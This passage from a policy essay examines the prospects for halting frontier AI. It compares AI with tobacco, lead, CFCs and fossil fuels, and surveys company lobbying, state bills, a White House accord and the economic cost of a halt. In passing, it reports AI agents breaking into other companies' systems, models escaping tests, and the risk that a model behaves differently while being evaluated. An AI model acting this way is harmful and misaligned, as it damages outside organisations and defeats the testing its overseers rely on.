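| Time from serious warnings to binding US limits on the product | 59 years (1950–2009) | 54 years (1922–76) | 4 years for aerosols, 13 for other uses | No national cap after 49 years | No statute yet |
| Substitutes | Poor until recently | Known from the start | Known but expensive | Poor at first, now good for electricity | Existing models for many tasks |
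| Number of producers | A few large ones | Four in the US by the 1970s | About half a dozen large ones | Thousands, many owned by states | About six leading US firms, and several in China |
| Visible victims | Very many, after decades | Workers at once, children much later | Almost none | Many, but hard to link to one company | Two hacked companies and some chatbot users |
| Liability | Forced the 1998 settlement | Small | Small | Many lawsuits, no damages at trial | Untested for a catastrophe |
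| Firms that gained from the rule | Philip Morris | Carmakers | DuPont and other large producers | Gas, wind and solar companies | Possibly auditors and today's leaders |

The clearest pattern, in the rows for substitutes and for firms that gained, is that a powerful business ended up on the same side as the regulators. Carmakers wanted unleaded petrol, DuPont wanted to sell replacements for CFCs, and gas companies wanted coal's customers. But no business of that size wanted cigarettes to disappear, and Philip Morris backed a law that guaranteed they would stay on the market.

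Visible victims mattered less than one might expect. Five deaths in a week led New York to ban leaded petrol, but the ban lapsed after about three years. Smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans every year, yet cigarettes stayed on sale. CFCs had almost no identifiable victims, but a frightening picture of the ozone hole helped to make up for that by showing people that something had already gone wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face had some of the same effect on Congress, where the AI Kill Switch Act quickly followed.

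By these standards, frontier AI's one large advantage over fossil fuels is that few companies produce it. The other conditions are less promising. If governments halted the training of better models, customers could keep using existing ones, but developers would have nothing new to sell, whereas DuPont had a more profitable chemical almost ready. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on AI for nearly all their income. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising and could survive a halt more easily, as DuPont could, though neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

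AI also lacks an equivalent of the catalytic converter, a valuable product that works only if the dangerous one is removed. Banks or insurers might turn against AI, as carmakers turned against leaded gasoline, if fraud and break-ins by AI agents cost them more than the agents saved them, but for now most large industries are AI's customers.

Liability could become more important. Tobacco companies argued that smokers chose the risk, but AI developers cannot say that of outsiders their models hurt, such as Hugging Face and Modal, which never agreed to it. However, tobacco lawsuits succeeded only after millions of people had fallen ill, and courts can make a company pay only if both survive the disaster. Lawsuits might therefore restrain developers over ordinary harms but do little to prevent the catastrophes that are people's main reason for wanting a halt.

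### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tobacco and oil executives publicly denied dangers that their own scientists had told them about. By contrast, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say openly that their technology could be extremely dangerous, and OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. A campaign to persuade the public that frontier AI is safe would have to contradict these statements.

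Casper and colleagues still see signs of the older industries' tactics in the debate over AI policy, and a company can be open about distant dangers while being evasive about nearer ones. AI companies still run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to publish, so they have some of the control that Ethyl had over lead research. The industry is also divided, and Zuckerberg's complaint about "doom" at rival laboratories is closer to what an oil executive might have said in the 1990s.

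A company may admit that its product is dangerous and still resist stopping it. ExxonMobil eventually acknowledged that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and from 2009 it said it supported a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist calling the tax a good talking point because it would never happen. The company apologised and said he did not speak for it. By then the argument had moved from whether warming was real to whether anything practical could replace oil. AI companies that accept the risks started at that later stage, arguing mostly about competition and feasibility. Better evidence of danger did a great deal to defeat Ethyl and DuPont, but it would not settle an argument about competition and feasibility.

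Scientists could measure lead in children's blood and ozone over Antarctica because the harm had been building up for years. By contrast, the worst fears about AI concern models that nobody has trained yet, so regulators have nothing comparable to measure.

The 1925 committee on leaded petrol had seven months, a small sample and a test that could detect only quick and obvious poisoning, so it was likely to find no harm whether or not the petrol was safe. An AI moratorium that ended when a model passed a short series of tests could fail in the same way if the dangerous behaviour took longer to appear, or if the model behaved differently during testing.

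### Were these cases chosen because the harm was real?

We now know that the critics of tobacco, lead, CFCs and fossil fuels were right. Companies have also fought accusations that turned out to be false, though historians have studied those cases less. Two examples are saccharin and Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that its American maker withdrew in 1983 because of hundreds of lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies did not find that it caused birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Silicone breast implants are a more mixed case. The FDA restricted them in 1992, and lawsuits bankrupted the manufacturer Dow Corning, which insisted that they did not cause diseases of the immune system. In 1999, an Institute of Medicine panel largely agreed, but it confirmed that implants often ruptured or needed further surgery.

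In an invented example, critics accuse 100 products of causing serious harm, and 20 of them do. The makers of 18 of those 20 fight back, and so do the makers of 60 of the 80 harmless ones. Of the 78 companies that fight, only 18, or 23%, sell something dangerous, which is barely more than the 20% among all the accused products. A historian who looks only at the dangerous products will find that 90% of their makers resisted, and may conclude that resistance is a sign of guilt, because the historian has not counted the makers of harmless products who also fought.

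Hiding evidence is a much stronger sign than lobbying that a company's product is dangerous. If the makers of 12 of the 20 dangerous products concealed damaging research, and the makers of only four of the 80 harmless ones did, then three-quarters of the companies that concealed research were selling a dangerous product. Brown & Williamson's papers and Midgley's letters were damning for this reason, and saccharin's makers had nothing similar to hide. Concealment is also the better test for AI, but detecting it depends on leaks, whistleblowers or legal powers to obtain documents.

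The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat these histories as evidence that AI is dangerous, but a weaker reason not to compare their outcomes. All four products were harmful, yet governments restricted CFCs within 13 years of the first warning and have still not banned cigarettes, so harm alone cannot explain the difference. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of substitutes from the effect of having few producers, especially since both applied to DuPont. The case of coal helps a little, because gas and renewables replaced some of it even though the fossil fuel industry as a whole has thousands of producers. This suggests that a good substitute can weaken an industry that would otherwise be very hard to stop.

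## When companies ask for regulation, do they accept being stopped?

Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law, which restricts cigarettes but forbids officials to ban them. AI companies have asked for regulation too. If the capture view is right, they will support rules that cost them little and oppose any that could stop a product. If they resist only because none of them can stop alone, they should welcome a strict rule as long as it also binds their competitors. Legislators have proposed several such rules since 2024, so we can compare what the companies said they wanted with what they did when a bill was close to becoming law.

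### California's shutdown bill

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could sue them for violations.

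The bill applied to every large developer doing business in California, so OpenAI would not have fallen behind Google by obeying it. Both companies opposed it anyway, as did Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. Meta worried about being held responsible for what other people did with its open models. Legislators partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, and so did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

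Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed as the bill did. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency and to have the state punish companies after a catastrophe rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. Legislators made many of these changes, although the attorney general could still sue before any harm occurred if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The AI Now Institute calls this a hedged statement that Anthropic was slow and reluctant to make. That seems fair, though Anthropic still went further than OpenAI, Google or Meta. Under Anthropic's main request, the state could have acted only after a catastrophe, so it could not have ordered a halt to prevent one.

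Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous. Like the companies, eight Democratic members of Congress had pressed for a veto, urging him to consider California's "innovation economy".

OpenAI's preference for a federal law would explain its opposition to state laws if it had consistently supported a strict federal one. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested such a law to the Senate, with an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke their licences. But in May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". That rule would have been federal and would have bound his American rivals too, so a dislike of state laws can't explain his answer, though fear of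 China could.

### What the later state laws left out

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, after a group of experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state focus on transparency. The new bill required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. It did not require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a dangerous model. One draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation.

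Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI then welcomed the law as a step towards a national standard, and Meta called it a positive step.

OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53, for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind groups that had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. Encode had filed a brief in that lawsuit, which gave OpenAI some reason to subpoena it, but the request about SB 53 went well beyond the lawsuit.

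The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad and said it might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to that of California's law. The new text dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the final version. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the super PAC network that campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's co-author.

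The evidence so far fits what the capture view predicts. In both states, the companies opposed or hesitated over a bill that could keep a model off the market, and most accepted a law without that power.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) gives a more favourable explanation for Anthropic's conduct. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He argues that transparency would produce the evidence for better rules later. Casper and colleagues make much the same argument for process regulation. Because Amodei says this evidence now exists, we can also check whether his explanation was sincere.

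### Three proposals for outside testing

In that essay, published in June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted developers to submit their models for testing and auditing, and officials to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. This is a form of pre-market approval, much stricter than anything Anthropic had supported in California.

Within five weeks Altman and Demis Hassabis had also published plans. Axios found that all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them, and wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. They disagreed about who should run it:

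- Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency. His version could block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis's was FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers and is paid for by them. His version would begin with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman's was the International Atomic Energy Agency. His version would certify countries and companies, and those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets.

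Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and Clark called it "excellent". A company can easily praise a plan that starts with voluntary reviews. But FINRA can expel a broker from the industry, so a similar body could become powerful if Congress made membership compulsory.

The plans would also suit large companies, as Stigler's theory predicts, because a start-up would have to hire the lawyers and security teams that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have. However, all three men would have only the most capable models tested.

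### September's calls for a law

Pressure on the companies grew after more of them disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. On 3 September, the sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, California and Illinois called on every frontier developer not to wait for governments and to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

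Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Other chief executives called for regulation around the same time, but they did not all mean the same thing. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who feared that the talks would leave the industry to police itself.

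There was little prospect of a law that autumn. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the executives' warnings running into "political intransigence" in Washington. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, thought a broad AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections. According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he was promoting a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" controlled by the companies, not the government. Much of the industry had fought a similar requirement in SB 1047, which would have made developers keep the ability to switch off their own models.

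A company takes little risk by endorsing a law that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a strict law would cost it $10 billion. Endorsing a nearly hopeless bill might raise the bill's chances by a tenth of a percentage point, an expected cost of $10 million. Endorsing a bill that is close to passing might raise its chances by ten percentage points, an expected cost of $1 billion. OpenAI's August 2024 letter against SB 1047 is therefore better evidence than Altman's 2026 plan of what the company would accept.

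### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed that frontier model developers should have four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that problems are fixed.

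A company that breaks one of these promises faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

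Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, so falsely claiming to have an independent auditor could be illegal. California can also fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety plan. If Anthropic wrote the accord's commitments into that plan, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking one, a small amount for a company of its size.

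The third commitment is weaker than it first appears. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as requiring outsiders to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve controls that worked as intended but were far too weak for a dangerous model. The company also chooses the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable.

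The first two layers depend on executives listening to their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before its models broke into other organisations' computers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also reports that Altman had said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If he keeps to that, the commitment will be more costly than anything in the accord.

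Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Meta, whose chief executive opposes slowing American releases by even a month, could sign it because it did not slow anyone down. The companies had shown they could all agree to something in public, but they had not agreed to the common limit on pace the state legislators had asked for. Antitrust law may have discouraged them from promising each other to hold back products, but it would not have prevented them from jointly asking Congress for a binding limit.

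### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October the news site Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

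The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that the judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

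Suppose evaluators find an imminent danger and report it within 72 hours, as the draft requires. If the department then takes two weeks to prepare its case and the court takes a month to decide, the model stays available for almost seven weeks after the danger is found. A judge might act within days in an obvious emergency. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model before justifying the order.

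The evaluators might also miss the danger. They could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The department could never set standards for them or decide what counted as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had been sceptical of the Senate talks in September, when others warned that the talks would lead to self-policing, but its own draft also allowed some self-policing.

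The draft bill also falls well short of what Amodei proposed in June. An aircraft manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe, whereas under the bill the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous.

After the Commerce Department's letter about Fable and the Defense Department's retaliation, Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. But a law can protect companies from arbitrary orders without making dangerous models so hard to stop. For example, it could allow a short suspension and require the government to defend it in court within a week. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

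Anthropic's explanations are hard to reconcile. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson said it represented the proposals the company had been promoting since June (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft left out some things the company wanted and that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He may well be right, but legislators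 received the draft and could not have known that he would disown parts of it.

The leak probably makes Anthropic look worse than its competitors, because their private proposals to Congress have not become public. It also supports Culpepper's argument about quiet politics, because the draft circulated among a few congressional offices without trouble, and Anthropic agreed to change it within days of the public seeing it.

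### Can safety work be a way of avoiding regulation?

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety techniques to influence the law, including by moving their activities outside existing rules. In federated learning, a company trains a model on data that stays on people's phones. This can protect privacy, but the company can also argue that rules about collecting data do not apply to it. Companies can make a similar argument about synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records.

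Companies can also shape rules that do not exist yet. If developers design the tests and benchmarks for dangerous abilities, regulators may adopt them as the definition of safety. Officials would then check whether a company has followed its own standards, and might never decide for themselves how much risk the public should accept. The accord's phrase "operating as intended" closely fits this description, as does the ban on government safety standards in Anthropic's draft.

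Yew and Judge describe what these techniques can do but do not show why a company adopted them. A test for bioweapons knowledge may prevent an attack and also help the test's designer avoid a stricter law. We also cannot tell from their argument how often regulators have given way.

Amodei answers this kind of criticism in his essays, writing that Anthropic has pushed for regulation even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that careful companies can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Voluntary practices can also become law. Several developers had published plans for managing catastrophic risks before SB 53 required such plans.

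That history is good evidence against the claim that voluntary standards always displace binding ones. It does less to address the worry about who writes the standards, because California mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. Companies can also abandon a voluntary practice, as Anthropic did with its promise to halt development if its safeguards fell behind.

### A fourteen-day wait

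In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The last two go well beyond the October draft, because they would affect how quickly companies develop new models as well as which ones they sell.

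Anthropic applied a small version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

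The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost worthless. If AI went through six more generations once it started to improve itself, waiting 14 days each time would add only 84 days, while the legal version would add between 360 and 540. The difference could mean that Anthropic fears losing its place to competitors, since the law would make them wait too. It could also mean that Anthropic wants credit for a proposal that Congress might never pass. Anthropic's shares, which by then traded publicly, rose about 8% early that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

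Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, so on his account the company would decide whether to stop.

### Where each company stands

The companies agree more about state laws than about federal ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the federal government for relief from state rules, and Meta also favours a single national approach. Anthropic opposed that year's proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, arguing that there was no federal standard to replace them. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety and civil rights. The draft is consistent with its earlier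 position because it offered a federal standard in exchange, but that standard was weak. xAI has challenged state laws in court.

The companies differ more over liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. In 2025 Google had told the White House that developers often have little control over how customers use their models and should not be responsible for misuse.

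OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| Company | Disclosure | Outside audit | Pre-market approval | Power to halt | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 (Sept 2025) | Supports (June 2026) | Supports (June 2026), but not in its draft bill (Oct 2026) | Supports for releases (June 2026), through a court only (Oct 2026) | Opposed Illinois shield (Apr 2026) |
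| OpenAI | Supported final RAISE Act (Dec 2025) | Supports (summer 2026) | For (May 2023), against (May 2025), for international certification (summer 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (Aug 2024), supports limits on access (summer 2026) | Backed Illinois shield (Apr 2026) |
| Google | Signed EU code (2025) | Supports (July 2026) | Voluntary at first (July 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024), open to a coordinated slowdown (July 2026) | Wants limits for developers (Mar 2025) |
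| Meta | Refused EU code (July 2025), welcomed SB 53 (Sept 2025) | Signed voluntary accord (Sept 2026) | Opposes delays (Aug 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) |
| xAI | Sued over California's training-data law (Dec 2025) | Signed voluntary accord (Sept 2026) | No clear position, though Musk praised Hassabis's plan (July 2026) | Musk supported SB 1047 (Aug 2024), xAI sued over Minnesota's ban (July 2026) | Musk supported SB 1047 (Aug 2024) |

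Companies support disclosure much more firmly than a power to stop them, which fits the capture view. Some of these positions, though, belong to chief executives, who do not always speak for the whole company. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield does not fit the capture view, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. Musk's support for SB 1047 may fit it, because xAI was then a young company trying to catch up, and a burden on the leaders might have helped xAI.

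The coordination view fits poorly with SB 1047 and Altman's 2025 testimony, where companies rejected strict rules that would have bound their American competitors too. It fits better with Anthropic's proposals for a legal speed limit. The view mainly concerns limits on training that also bind Chinese developers, and nobody has tested it on those yet because no legislature has voted on one.

The next Congress could provide a better test, without waiting for a treaty. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei says he wants. The MONITOR Act would create the kind of licensing that Altman recommended in 2023. If either bill comes close to passing, both men will have to decide whether to support a power that officials could use against their own companies' next models.

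## What would a halt cost, and does the cost grow with time?

If governments avoid stopping industries whose investment they need, as Lindblom argued, a halt on AI should become harder to order with every data centre that companies build. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The combined forecast rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October, and all four companies planned to spend more in 2027.

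A halt would not waste all of this money. Chips lose most of their value within a few years anyway, and a company that had to stop training new models could still use its chips to run existing ones.

### Who has money in AI

The four companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their own profits. In the year to September 2026 they had $62 billion in cash left after their investments, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They now rely more on outside funding. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) calls this a move "from cash flows to debt". Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of new data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them once they open.

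Pension funds and property trusts increasingly hold claims on data centres, according to Columbia Business School. A halt that left the buildings empty could hurt people saving for retirement who never chose to invest in AI. Their fund managers would have a reason to oppose a halt alongside the AI companies.

AI developers have grown even faster than the companies that host their models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that model developers now produce a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

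Customers' dependence is harder to measure. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models, counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that it handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. This increase overstates how much more people rely on AI, because agents sent most of the November tokens and often reread their own work dozens of times during one task. OpenRouter may also have taken customers from its competitors.

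Surveys show slower growth. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by the summer of 2023 and 34% by early 2025. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, report that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

### Why the boom has added so little to American GDP

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, found that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026 and had lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

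Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP. They would have spent some of that without the boom, so Furman counts only the amount above the earlier trend, which is 1.3% of GDP. He assumes about three-quarters of this goes on imports, mainly computers, which add to other countries' GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American builders and manufacturers. Their workers' spending adds a little more, but the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing.

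The stock market has mattered about as much as the construction. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that the boom, including this extra spending, has raised GDP by 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year.

An earlier calculation by Furman gave a very different impression. He found that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, but he did not subtract imports. He also cautioned at the time that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower (Fortune, 2025). Using the 92% as the cost of a halt therefore greatly overstates that cost.

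According to the Fed's model, if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. By comparison, American GDP fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09.

A halt might still do more damage than the model predicts. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model represents the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock. A sudden government order could frighten lenders in a way that a gradual slowdown would not. Furman also had Claude run the simulations, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has a stake in the answer. But the Fed publishes its model, so anyone can repeat the simulations.

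The effect of construction on GDP grows with time. If spending stays at the rate Furman expects by the end of 2026, it will have raised GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, it will have raised GDP by 0.7%. The dependence view is therefore right that the cost of a halt grows, but an economy could survive losses of this size. A president who watches the stock market may find them harder to accept, as Trump did when Nvidia's shares fell.

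### How much would AI chips lose in value?

The loss to companies that own AI chips depends heavily on what a halt forbids. Nvidia (2026) reported $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue for the year ending in January 2026. Suppose all of this was for AI chips, although some was for networking equipment. Suppose also that the chips were new when the government announced the halt, and that they last five years and lose a fifth of their original price each year. Google expects its servers to last six years.

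No company discloses how many of its chips it uses for training, so suppose half train models and half run them. If training stops, owners can switch the training chips to inference, but this doubles the supply of computing for inference and lowers its price. Suppose the switched chips lose half their value and the chips already used for inference keep theirs.

- **All use stops at once.** The chips become worthless, and their owners lose $193.7 billion.
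- **Training stops at once, but inference continues.** The training chips cost $96.9 billion and lose half their value, or about $48 billion.
- **Training stops after two years' notice.** By then all the chips together are worth $116.2 billion, and the half that train models are worth $58.1 billion. They lose half of that, or about $29 billion.

The weakest assumption is that switched chips lose half their value. If owners could not reuse them at all, the losses under the two training bans would double, to about $97 billion and $58 billion. If customers wanted so much inference that the extra supply did not affect prices, those losses would disappear. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that the losses might be small. But some of today's customers may be building products expecting better models,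 and they would buy less if those models never came.

Who would fight a halt also depends on what it bans. If all AI use stopped, every chip owner would lose, along with lenders, pension funds and anyone who uses AI at work. A ban on training alone would let customers keep the services they already have, and a cloud company that mainly rents out chips for inference might lose little. Opposition would come mostly from frontier developers, whose share prices depend on better models, and from Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips. These companies are few and have a lot to lose, so by Olson's reasoning they would organise easily.

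In this example, two years' notice would save chip owners about $19 billion, but it would not reduce Nvidia's losses, because its future sales would still fall. Notice would help less if companies had already promised to buy more equipment. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for computing equipment, energy and other supplies. Notice would also allow two more years of the activity the government considered dangerous. During that time, the industry could get the law repealed, and developers would have a reason to train as many powerful models as they could before the deadline.

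None of these figures includes the chips that companies have bought since January. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October, more than double the figure a year earlier. At that rate, a year's chips would cost about $430 billion, and an immediate ban on training would cost their owners about $108 billion. American courts would be unlikely to make the government compensate them.

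The potential loss will not grow forever, though, because it keeps growing only while annual spending on chips does. If companies bought $400 billion of chips every year, those still in use just after the fifth purchase would be worth $400 billion, $320 billion, $240 billion, $160 billion and $80 billion, or $1.2 trillion in total. A year later the total would be the same, because the chips would have lost $400 billion in value and companies would have bought $400 billion of new ones.

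Spending may keep growing. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the construction boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the motorways took.

### The growth that a halt might prevent

Falling chip values could be a small part of the cost of a halt. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI able to do most human work could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Companies could use the profits from the first AI workers to build more, so the size of the workforce would no longer depend on the number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about even. Both have since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they now have a financial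 interest in the idea.

If they are right, the cost of a halt rises steeply as AI improves. Suppose the world economy is about to grow by 30% in a year, and a halt holds growth to 3%. At the end of the year, output will be about 21% lower than it would have been. A halt on today's AI would cost far less. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far.

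Supporters of a halt can answer that AI able to replace most workers is also the AI they fear most. The potential gain and the potential danger would increase together, so a large gain does not by itself show that a halt would be a mistake. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility that regulation might prevent such growth, but they doubt that governments could sustain the regulation, because it would take lasting global cooperation while the cost of training kept falling.

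### "The Closing Window"

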